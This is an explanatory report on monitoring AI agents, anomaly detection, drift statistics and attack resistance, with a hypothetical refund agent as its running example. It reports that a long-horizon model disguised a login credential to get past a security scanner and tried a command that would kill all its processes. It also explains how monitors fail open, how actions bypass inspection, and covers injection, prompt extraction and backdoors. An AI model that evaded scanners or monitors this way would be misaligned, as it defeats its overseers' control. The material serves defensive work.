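Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight, which seems too broad. Language models generated the study's runs from templates of known incidents, and only 216 runs were held out for estimating error rates. More importantly, a rule that compares a payment with a limit tests the harmful quantity directly, so it doesn't depend on inferring an agent's purpose from its commands.

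A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to score text and flags any text whose score passes a threshold. The best-documented example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. The company generated training examples from a "constitution", written rules about what the model may help with, and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a first prototype refused too many harmless requests, and that an updated version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The company's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the updated version also added 23.7% to computing costs and reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

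The next version starts with a linear probe, which needs much less computation because it uses activations the model computes anyway. The probe multiplies these activations by learned weights and adds up the results to score each token, a word or part of a word. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training they averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not cause a whole reply to be flagged. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

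The developers ran this system on a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode, in which the classifiers record decisions but do not enforce them. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic estimates that applying it to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would increase computation by roughly 1%.

Anthropic presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues report a smaller drop, from the 0.073% of production traffic that their own implementation of the older design refused. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The saving in computation is much clearer, since the final system used 3.5% as much as the older design. A buyer told that a filter is "87% better" should ask which earlier version the supplier compared it with.

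Delay varies just as widely. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives under 50 milliseconds as the typical limit for a filter that must finish before the main model starts. *RealGuard* (2026) compares two safeguard models of about 8 billion parameters each. GuardReasoner took 792 milliseconds per check. RealGuard, which reasons in its internal states instead of writing its reasoning out, took 57 milliseconds and was slightly more accurate on requests. A delay of 0.8 seconds would cause an awkward pause at every turn of a phone call, but it hardly matters for an agent that answers email.

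Average error rates can hide poor performance on particular kinds of request. *COGNIT-Guard* reports a test in which a classifier not trained for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions containing alarming keywords (35.7%). One such question asked whether posting radical slogans abroad was a crime. The retailer's customers have good reasons to write "fraud", "stolen card" and "chargeback", so its test set should include many harmless emails with those words.

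A third method is to give a general language model the policy as text and have it judge each action. The model can apply rules that can't be written as patterns, and the retailer can change the policy by editing the text. The model usually needs more computation than a small classifier, and its answers can vary.

Claude Code's judge first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons in writing about whatever it flagged. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to, for instance by taking a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite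 its history.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart for Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The judge examined the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route in four of these and stopped to ask the user in three. The judge also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three attack categories. The high approval rate means that the judge rarely interrupts anyone, but it is not evidence that the approvals were right. Both companies tested their own products, and neither account reports how long a check takes.

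The judge's input matters as much as the choice of model. Anthropic gives its judge only the user's messages and the proposed actions. It removes the agent's own messages, because the agent could otherwise persuade the judge to make a bad decision, and tool results, because they may contain injections. The retailer should not copy this arrangement exactly, because a customer asking for a refund may be the attacker, whereas in Claude Code the user is the person whose wishes count. The retailer's judge should base its decision on the proposed refund, the order record and the policy, and treat the customer's email as a claim to check.

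### Stacked filters and cascades

When several filters can each block a request, their false positives accumulate. If three independent filters each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block about 1.5% (1 − 0.995³). On 9,980 harmless customer emails a day, that is about 149 wrongly blocked, compared with about 50 for a single filter.

Real filters are seldom independent. The total can range from 0.5%, if all three err on the same emails, to 1.5%, if they never err on the same email. Overlap in these errors affects fewer harmless customers, but overlap in the attacks that filters miss means the second and third filters add almost no protection. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The probe and a small classifier together also let through fewer attacks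 than the two separate classifiers did. The retailer would likewise gain more from a text scan plus a payment limit than from two text scans.

In a cascade, the first stage examines everything, and the second examines only what the first has flagged and makes the final decision. Many false alarms are therefore acceptable at the first stage. In the shadow test by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which uses more compute. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, and those exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

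A cascade misses more harm than its first stage would alone, because a bad action gets through if either stage clears it. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, the second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% but increased missed overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%. The retailer might accept more misses for a $30 refund. For a change to a customer's bank details, it might prefer to use only the cautious first stage and send everything flagged to staff.

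Wrong blocks also become more likely as a task gets longer. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action and independent errors, an agent is wrongly blocked at least once in about 2% of tasks with five checked actions and about 33% of tasks with a hundred. If every block ended the session, long tasks would often fail because of a false positive, which is why Anthropic lets the agent continue after a denial.

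### Harm spread over several steps

Checking messages one at a time can miss harm that depends on the connection between them. In the simplest case, the connection is between a question and its answer. Attackers got a model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer seemed harmless when classified without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that assesses the question and answer together. Testers then found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 with the separate classifiers. The rate fell by about half, although two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The new classifier also needed 50% more computation, which led the developers to the cascade.

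An agent's related actions can be hours or days apart. Suppose a customer has a $380 order and asks for four partial refunds of $95 over a week, each for a different damaged item. Each request is below both the $100 limit and the value of the order, so the full $380 is refunded without any staff review. A running total for each order would stop this particular trick, but the retailer has to anticipate the need for one.

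OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a harder version of the problem. The company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped at a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one task, a security scanner blocked the model's use of a login credential, and the model disguised the credential so the scanner would not recognise it. Individual steps could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

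OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it grows, checking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI restored limited access after these safeguards were in place.

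The evidence for the monitor is encouraging but limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations and reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but gives no numbers. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, and did no damage only because it timed out. The rating seems to reflect what happened more than what the model attempted. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, and was still adjusting the monitor to reduce needless interruptions.

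A monitor that reviews sequences also has to act in time. Felicia and colleagues count an alert as early if it comes within three steps of the violation. That may be soon enough for a coding agent that needs many steps to do damage, but a refund takes only one. The retailer's monitor would have to finish its review before the payment tool releases the money, or the nightly review will only record the loss. The text to review also grows with every step, and participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues singled out long agent tasks as a strain on monitoring budgets.

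### How inspection fails

Some actions never reach the inspection point. The judge in Codex receives only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it never examines what the agent does inside. Users can also bypass inspection unintentionally. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. OpenAI's documentation for Codex warns that such broad rules often erase the sandbox boundary. Advance approval is common elsewhere too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Claude Code now suspends the broadest of these rules while its judge is on.

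A bypass shows up as an action with no matching inspection record. If the payment provider lists 412 refunds for Tuesday and the inspection log has 405 approvals, seven refunds bypassed inspection. This comparison needs no AI, but it has to start from the payment provider's list because the inspection log doesn't include refunds that were never inspected.

Scattered logs also make it hard to trace a case, because the email system, model provider, gateway and payment tool may each keep a record with different clocks and case numbers. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring. The retailer can test for it by picking one refund at random and asking somebody to reconstruct the case from email to payment. If that takes two days, or if nobody can say which attachment the model read, an investigation after an attack will be no faster or more complete. A single case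 number, created when the email arrives and copied into every record, prevents much of this problem.

Alerts can also reach people who do nothing with them. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly. The signs of this problem are a growing queue, alerts without an owner, and cases that staff close in seconds without a note.

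Near-universal approval is another sign. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers were not protecting their own work, which may have made them careless. Still, the decline within sessions is a good reason for the retailer to send its staff few cases and occasionally slip in a test case with a known answer.

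Monitoring can expose private data. The retailer's filter may remove card numbers before the model reads an email, while a logging program stores the original in full. More people may have access to that log than to the order system. To find such leaks, the retailer can send in an email with an invented card number and search every log for it a day later. Even when names are removed, the times and details of an agent's activity can help an outsider identify its user, as Rao and colleagues note.

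The last failure is easy to overlook because customers notice nothing. A monitor fails open if requests proceed unchecked when it crashes or takes too long, and fails closed if they wait or stop. Claude Code fails closed when it runs without a screen and reaches its limit of denials, terminating because there is nobody to ask. A payment tool that waits two seconds for the judge's answer and then pays anyway fails open, and an attacker may be able to cause the delay with a very long attachment. In the log, this appears as a gap in decisions while payments continue, or as a run of approvals without scores. A filter left in shadow mode looks similar from outside because it flags bad refunds but doesn't stop them.

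The retailer can decide separately for each action what happens if the monitor is down. An order search may proceed, while a refund should wait in a queue for staff. The retailer should then switch the monitor off in a test environment, submit a $400 refund on an $89 order, and see whether the payment goes out.

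## Defining anomalies and setting thresholds

An anomaly is an observation that departs from a stated baseline by more than a stated threshold. It can be an attack or an error, but it can also be legitimate activity, such as a rush of honest claims about faulty kettles. Checking a supplier's claim to "detect anomalies" requires knowing the baseline and the threshold.

### Four tasks with one name

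"Anomaly detection" can mean at least four different tasks.

| Task | What the software examines | Typical baseline | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bad records | Training or reference data | Other records of the same kind | An order record with a delivery date before the order date |
| Flagging unusual messages | One input or output | Past emails and replies | An email with 40,000 characters of invisible text |
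| Flagging unusual behaviour | The actions of an agent, customer or employee | Past actions in similar cases | The agent searches 300 orders to answer one email |
| Detecting drift | A whole population of requests | The mix of requests in an earlier period | Emails about refunds rise from 20% to 30% of the total |

Software for one of these tasks rarely does another. A drift measure compares thousands of emails at once, so it cannot identify which one to block. A filter that checks messages one at a time may pass every email in a week when refund requests double, because no single request is unusual.

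Unusual behaviour includes plain mistakes as well as signs of an attack. *TrajAD* (2026), which describes a detector for agents' runs, lists mistakes such as invented tool parameters, endless loops and redundant actions that each look sensible alone. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a compromised agent may stay available and produce plausible routine output while its sequence of tool calls is abnormal.

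### Single events, contexts and groups

The standard vocabulary comes from Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, a survey that separates point, contextual and collective anomalies.

A point anomaly is a single observation that stands out from all the others. If nearly every refund request in the past year was for $10 to $100, a request for $400 is a point anomaly.

A contextual anomaly is a value that is unusual in one context but normal in another. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a shopper who spends $100 a week, except at Christmas, when they spend $1,000. Spending $1,000 in a week in July would be anomalous. For the refund agent, an $89 refund is normal on an $89 order but anomalous on a $39 order. A detector that uses only the payment log will miss this, because the log does not contain the value of the order.

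In a collective anomaly, related observations are unusual together, although each may be ordinary alone. Suppose 40 customers on one street email in the same week to report missing headphones. Each email resembles hundreds of honest ones, so the software has to group claims by street address to find the pattern. The cause could be a fraud ring or a courier stealing packages, and more evidence is needed to tell which.

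The 2009 survey found that most research had dealt with simple anomalies, while the interesting ones in most applications were complex. A supplier can still choose an easy case for its demonstration, so the retailer should ask to see the software find something like the 40 headphone claims.

### Known attacks and unexpected departures

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) distinguishes anomaly detection, which treats everything unusual as suspect, from "policy detection", in which somebody decides in advance what behaviour is undesirable. Matching text against lists of known attack wording is a form of policy detection. These lists give staff a specific reason for each alert, but broadening a pattern to catch more variants also makes it match more harmless text.

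An anomaly detector can flag an attack that nobody has seen before if the attack changes something the detector measures. Its alerts contain less information about the cause, so staff need longer to investigate them.

The two strategies also need different data. A strict anomaly detector can learn from normal traffic alone, while a classifier needs labelled examples of attacks. These are harder to collect, and Chandola and colleagues doubt that a set covering every kind of abnormal behaviour is easy to obtain. Products advertised as anomaly detection are sometimes classifiers. They may recognise a familiar attack in new words, but their test results are weak evidence of how well they detect unfamiliar kinds of attack.

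### From a baseline to an alert

The retailer could set up a detector in six steps.

1. Choose the unit. It might be an email, a tool call, a whole case, a customer's claims over 90 days or a week of traffic.
2. Build the baseline from a period that staff have checked, and record its dates and the versions of the model and prompt.
3. Choose a score that measures how far each unit lies from the baseline.
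4. Set a threshold above which the software raises an alert.
5. Decide what follows an alert, and who receives it.
6. Revise the baseline when normal activity changes, after somebody has established why it changed.

The simplest anomaly score for a single number is how many standard deviations it is from the average. The standard deviation measures the usual spread. If refunds average $45 with a standard deviation of $20, a refund of $95 scores 2.5 and one of $400 scores almost 18.

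Text requires a different measure of distance. A small model can turn each email into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is the average distance from a new email to, say, the five closest emails in the baseline. A customer's email in Welsh would score high, and so might an email containing a hidden instruction to pay $400.

The retailer can set a threshold using the baseline's scores. If it chooses the score that 99% of normal emails stay below, normal traffic of 10,000 emails a day will produce about 100 alerts. If staff have time for only 15, the threshold must rise to about the 99.85th percentile. This sets the workload but not the share of attacks caught, which the retailer can estimate only by planting test attacks. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitor for multi-agent systems, leaves the choice of threshold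 to the user because catching more anomalies can mean more false alarms.

### Measuring drift

Drift in the mix of requests appears as a difference between two sets of proportions. Suppose that in March 50% of the retailer's emails were about where a parcel was, 30% were about products and 20% were about returns and refunds. In June the shares were 40%, 30% and 30%.

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current borrowers still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. If p is a category's share in the baseline and q its share now, the index is the sum of (q − p) · ln(q/p) over all categories:

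- Parcels: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) ≈ 0.022
- Products: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30/0.30) = 0
- Returns and refunds: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.041

The total is about 0.063. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term can be negative and a rise in one category cannot cancel a fall in another.

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher indicates a material change. The retailer's PSI of 0.063 would count as no substantial change, even though the emails most likely to cost it money have risen by half.

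These cut-offs have little justification. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to an example Lewis gave in 1994, with no link to a defined size of shift or to chance variation between samples. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, likewise objects that people apply them without considering error rates. The cut-offs also vary between sources. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* uses 0.2 as the cut-off for a severe difference between two distributions.

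A statistical test estimates how often a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance if nothing had changed. A two-sample test does this for two batches of data, such as March's order values and June's. For each value, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates the share of each batch at or below it, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. It suits order values but not email topics, which have no natural order, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023).

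The retailer can use the PSI itself to test for a change in topics if it treats the March shares as fixed. Potgieter and colleagues note that with no real change and a large enough sample, the number of emails times the PSI follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of categories minus one. With three categories and no real change, this product exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. A PSI of 0.063 from 50 emails gives a product of 3.1, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about one time in five. The same PSI from 10,000 emails gives about 630, which is too large for chance to be a serious explanation.

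But with that many emails, the test also flags trivial changes as significant, such as a shift of one percentage point from parcels to refunds. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. Under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance is 0.15%, although few bankers would consider the change important.

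Fixed cut-offs have the opposite problem with small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated batches of 50 borrowers in ten equal categories, with no real change, and the PSI still reached 0.25 in 23.6% of the batches. When they simulated 500 borrowers with a moderate shift, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of batches, which they regard as a failure to detect change. The second criticism is less convincing, because the true index in that simulation was 0.1 and a large sample should give a value near it, so the cut-off fails there only if a shift of that size matters to the user.

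Minitab's documentation states that the population stability index (PSI) tends to increase with sample size, so larger samples may justify larger thresholds. This is hard to reconcile with the chi-square result, under which the PSI from an unchanged population shrinks as the sample grows.

The retailer can use a simulation method from du Pisanie and colleagues to find a cut-off for its own sample size. A program draws a random batch of that size from the March shares and calculates its PSI. It repeats this thousands of times, and the cut-off is the PSI that only 5% of the batches exceed. This controls false alarms, but the retailer still can't tell from it which changes matter.

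Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose a test that starts from the largest change the organisation can tolerate in any category. If the retailer chooses five percentage points, the move from 20% to 30% is twice the limit. For reports to managers, du Pisanie and colleagues favour the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each category. Here it is 40% + 30% + 20%, or 90%, which is easier to explain than 0.063.

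The PSI also depends on how the retailer sorts its emails. If a topic appears that had no share in March, the formula gives infinity, so rare topics should go into an "other" category. If the retailer replaces the program that assigns the topics, the PSI may jump even though the customers have not changed. The PSI measures only the inputs, so when a new law changes the correct reply to an old question, it can stay at zero while the agent's answers become wrong.

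### Rare attacks and false alarms

Alerts about single emails have a different statistical problem. When attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alerts than real ones, as Axelsson described for computer break-ins.

Suppose the agent receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. It raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alerts are for real attacks. The following table shows the effect of lower false-positive rates.

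| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

At two minutes an alert, reviewing the alerts in the first row would take about 336 hours, and those in the second about 36. Catching every attack would hardly help, since 100 true alerts among 9,999 false ones would still be only 1% of the total. In an earlier example with the same error rates, about one alert in seven was real, only because attacks were more frequent, at 20 in 10,000 emails.

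Axelsson's example was a small computer network with a million log entries a day and two break-ins that affected ten entries each. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate had to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At that false-positive rate, a detection rate of 70% still made 58% of the alarms real. His frequencies were rough estimates, but false alarms are the limiting factor for any rare attack. He also expected that security staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

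The retailer could improve these odds somewhat without a better detector. It could judge whole cases instead of single steps, because false alarms, like wrong blocks, add up over the steps of a case. It could also examine only the riskier traffic. Suppose 50,000 of the million emails carry attachments, and 80 of the 100 attacks are among them. The detector with the 1% false-positive rate would raise 72 true alerts and about 499 false ones on those emails, so roughly one alert in eight would be true. But the retailer would miss the 20 attacks without attachments as well as eight with them.

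### Measured error rates on agent traffic

False-positive rates in recent experiments with agents are far above 0.1%. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested detectors on recorded sessions of tool-calling agents. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which an adversary had altered what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. The detectors learned from embeddings of this content in labelled sessions, so they were closer to attack classifiers than to strict anomaly detectors.

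The detector that ranked sessions best overall, a combination of many decision trees, caught 92.7% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the normal ones. On a second dataset of 999 shorter sessions with subtler attacks, the same method caught 64.3% and wrongly flagged 27.4%. If the refund agent handled 10,000 sessions a day and 20 of them were attacked, the rates from the first dataset would produce about 19 true alerts and 709 false ones a day.

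Zavrak also tested how well a detector works without the content, measuring the chance that it scores a random attacked session higher than a random normal one (guessing would give 50%). A detector that used tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments reached 64%, while one of the same design with access to the content reached 91.7%. A retailer that strips the content from its logs to protect customers' privacy therefore loses much of the detector's ability to identify attacks.

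The test method mattered almost as much. The 64% figure comes from tasks that were not in the training data. When the same tasks could appear in both training and testing, a detector without access to the content seemed to reach 89.8%, apparently because it had learned to recognise the tasks. The retailer should ask whether a supplier tested its detector on new tasks.

Even the stricter results may overstate how well the detectors work. All the attacks in the main dataset targeted one model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detectors may partly have recognised that model's writing style, as Zavrak concedes. They also judged each session only after it ended, too late to stop an action such as a refund.

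In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model to read logs of agents' actions. The model scored 74% on a set of multiple-choice security questions. Given 30 logs to classify, it labelled 9 of the 15 malicious ones as malicious, but also 10 of the 15 harmless ones. It cleared none of the harmless logs, labelling the other five "suspicious". In one false alarm, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it, an ordinary reporting job that the model mistook for data theft.

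Because there were only 15 harmless logs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%, but any rate in that range would make the detector unusable on its own. Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. The problem did not show up in the good exam score.

*TraceAegis* (2025) is closer to anomaly detection in the strict sense, because it checks an agent's runs against templates of expected behaviour. According to Zavrak, it reports an F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of anomalies caught. Precision falls as anomalies become rarer, so an F1 score from a test set with many anomalies would overstate performance on live traffic.

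### Normal-looking attacks and moving baselines

Attackers can make an attack resemble ordinary activity, which Chandola and colleagues list among the field's main difficulties. In one of Zavrak's tests, a detector caught 86.9% of the sessions in which the attacker had altered both a tool's input and its output, but only 36.8% of those in which the attacker had altered the input alone, a sample of just 57 sessions. Replacing one file path or identifier with another barely changes the embedding. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be an $89 refund on an $89 order, paid to the wrong person. Comparing the payee with the buyer would catch it, but a score for general unusualness probably would not.

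Some attacks produce nothing unusual for months. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes backdoors hidden in a model's weights, which do not affect behaviour until a particular trigger appears. Even then, according to the survey, monitoring cannot distinguish the triggered response from intended behaviour without knowledge of the trigger. This seems too pessimistic for actions with fixed limits, because a payment tool that rejects $400 payments does so whatever caused the request.

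Harmless changes can cause far larger departures from the baseline. If the retailer installs a new model that searches each order twice, every case departs from the baseline on the same morning. A holiday or a product recall can have a similar effect. The retailer should therefore note planned changes next to the alerts and build a new baseline after changing the model.

A baseline can also include bad behaviour. If an injection was already working in March, a detector built on March's traffic will treat the resulting refunds as normal. Chandola and colleagues warn that learning from such unlabelled data assumes the data contain very few anomalies. Staff should check at least a random sample of the baseline period by hand and remove any attacks they find.

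Baselines that update themselves can also miss gradual changes. Suppose the software raises an alert when a week's refunds exceed the average of the previous four weeks by more than 20%, and fraud makes the total grow by 5% a week. Each week's total is then only about 13% above the moving average, so the software raises no alert. After 26 weeks, weekly refunds are more than three and a half times their original level. A comparison with that original level would have raised an alert in the fourth week.

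The retailer can run both comparisons, using the moving average to find sudden jumps and a fixed baseline to find slow growth. It may have to build its own storage for the baselines, since the same survey of agent security reports that current agent frameworks do not maintain behavioural baselines across sessions. Whoever replaces the fixed baseline should keep the old one and record the reason for the change, so that an investigator can later rerun the comparison.

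## Defining and testing resistance to attack

Resistance to attack concerns whether attackers achieve their goals, while anomaly detection concerns whether the system notices the attack. An attack can succeed even if it is detected, or fail without anyone noticing it. A supplier who claims that a product resists attack should be able to say which attackers and goals the claim covers and how it was tested.

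### Resistance, robustness, resilience and security

ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard on the quality of software and other IT products, has the closest thing to an official definition of resistance. According to arc42, a website on software quality, the standard defines resistance as a product's capability to "sustain operations while under attack from a malicious actor". The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) added the term as one part of security. In the wording that arc42 quotes, security also includes giving people and other products only the access to data that their authorisation allows.

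This definition of resistance fits denial of service, in which the attacker tries to stop a system from working, but it fits the refund agent less well. An agent that pays $400 to anybody who hides an instruction in a PDF is still operating, so in this narrow sense it has resisted the attack. (The standard puts unauthorised changes to data under integrity, a separate part of security.) For AI systems, a more useful definition of resistance is the degree to which a system keeps its required properties against a specified attacker. The refund agent's required properties include staying online, paying the right amount and keeping customers' addresses private.

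Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under varied conditions, whether or not anyone is attacking. Rabanser and colleagues measured it without an attacker by rewording customers' requests. Researchers who study attacks often use the word more narrowly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that "robustness" is a common name for the ability to withstand such attacks. They treat robustness as worst-case performance and accuracy as average performance. A supplier could therefore call a model robust because it copes with typing errors or because it withstood attacks. The distinction also matters in law, since Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have both robustness and cybersecurity.

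Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going during a disruption and to recover afterwards. A retailer that loses money to the same injection attack every month but recovers it within an hour is resilient, even though it has little resistance to the attack.

| Property | A test for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Resistance | Send 300 receipts with hidden instructions and count the refunds that break the policy |
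| Robustness | Send honest claims with typing errors and in broken English, and compare the decisions |
| Resilience | Take the order system offline for ten minutes and time the return to normal service |
| Security | Test resistance, and also check that a former employee's password no longer opens the logs |

### What a claim of resistance has to specify

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage in its life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. A claim of resistance also needs to state the number of attempts, which their classification does not include.

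The taxonomy lists four attacker goals. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system, for example by sending the refund agent into an endless task. An integrity violation makes the system produce the attacker's result, such as a forbidden refund. A privacy compromise extracts restricted information, such as another customer's address. Misuse enablement gets around limits on what the model may produce, for example by persuading the retailer's agent to write a scam email. Good test results against attacks with one goal are weak evidence that the system resists attacks with the others.

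Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. White-box tests are useful because they show the worst case. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can develop attacks on a model with public weights, and those attacks can also work on other models.

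An attacker's access determines which attacks are possible. Anyone can email the refund agent, which gives them what Vassilev and colleagues call query access. An attacker with resource control can change material that the system reads while running, such as a receipt or delivery note. Control of the training data or the model itself is usually harder to get.

Recent black-box methods for fooling a classifier typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A test that stops after 50 queries is therefore weak evidence that a classifier would resist an attacker who can automate queries for a few hours.

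A complete claim for the refund agent might be that a customer has at most a 5% chance of getting a refund that the policy forbids, if the customer can send emails with attachments, has read the public returns policy but not the agent's prompt, and makes up to 100 attempts. Unlike "resistant to prompt injection", this claim can be tested and shown to be false.

### Attacks on predictive systems

Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive systems, which assign labels or scores, separately from generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. The retailer may well have both, if a fraud model scores each claim before the agent answers it.

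In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a working model misclassifies it. Researchers have done this by changing images too slightly for people to notice and by putting stickers on road signs. Real attackers often use cruder methods. In one case described in the taxonomy, researchers identified 100 evasion attacks among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing webpages could not confidently classify. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. In another, US prosecutors said that a man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A test set that contains only mathematically optimised attacks would not cover these methods.

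Poisoning attacks happen during training. Some degrade the whole model, some change its output only for a few chosen inputs, and some plant a backdoor, whose trigger can be as simple as a small patch in an image. The attacker usually adds or alters training data, but may also change the model's parameters directly.

Poisoning is difficult when outsiders have no influence on training. The documented cases mostly involve systems that kept learning from new data after release. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users had manipulated it for less than 24 hours. The retailer would take a similar risk if it retrained its fraud model every month on recently closed claims. A fraud ring could first file many small claims that pass, so that the model learns to treat the ring's addresses as safe.

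Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. Data reconstruction recovers individual records, and property inference recovers facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of people with a sensitive characteristic. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it learns from, so a simple attack guesses that a record was included if the model's error on it is below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, correctly guessing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

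Model extraction recovers details of a model from its answers. Attackers generally cannot make an exact copy, but an approximate one may be good enough for developing evasion attacks without alerting the owner.

### Attacks on generative systems

Some attacks on a generative system begin before the deployer rents or downloads the model. Developers collect training text from a huge number of websites, and an attacker can buy a web domain that a public dataset links to and replace its contents. Companies also build on third-party models, which may contain backdoors. Researchers have created backdoors that survived later fine-tuning or safety training. Vassilev and colleagues classify both data poisoning of this kind and backdoored models as supply-chain attacks. The retailer is unlikely to find a backdoor by inspecting a model, so it depends on the provider's care and on limits in its own tools.

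In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the main user of the system. These attacks include jailbreaks, direct prompt injection and attempts to extract the hidden prompt. For certain combinations of models and datasets, a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts. The retailer should therefore assume that customers can read its prompt, and leave out passwords, staff names and the exact rules for spotting fraud.

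In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the user. Vassilev and colleagues list demonstrations in which injected instructions made models give false summaries, send a user's data to an outside address, or stop using a search tool. An email could also contain instructions for an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts, which would spread the attack automatically.

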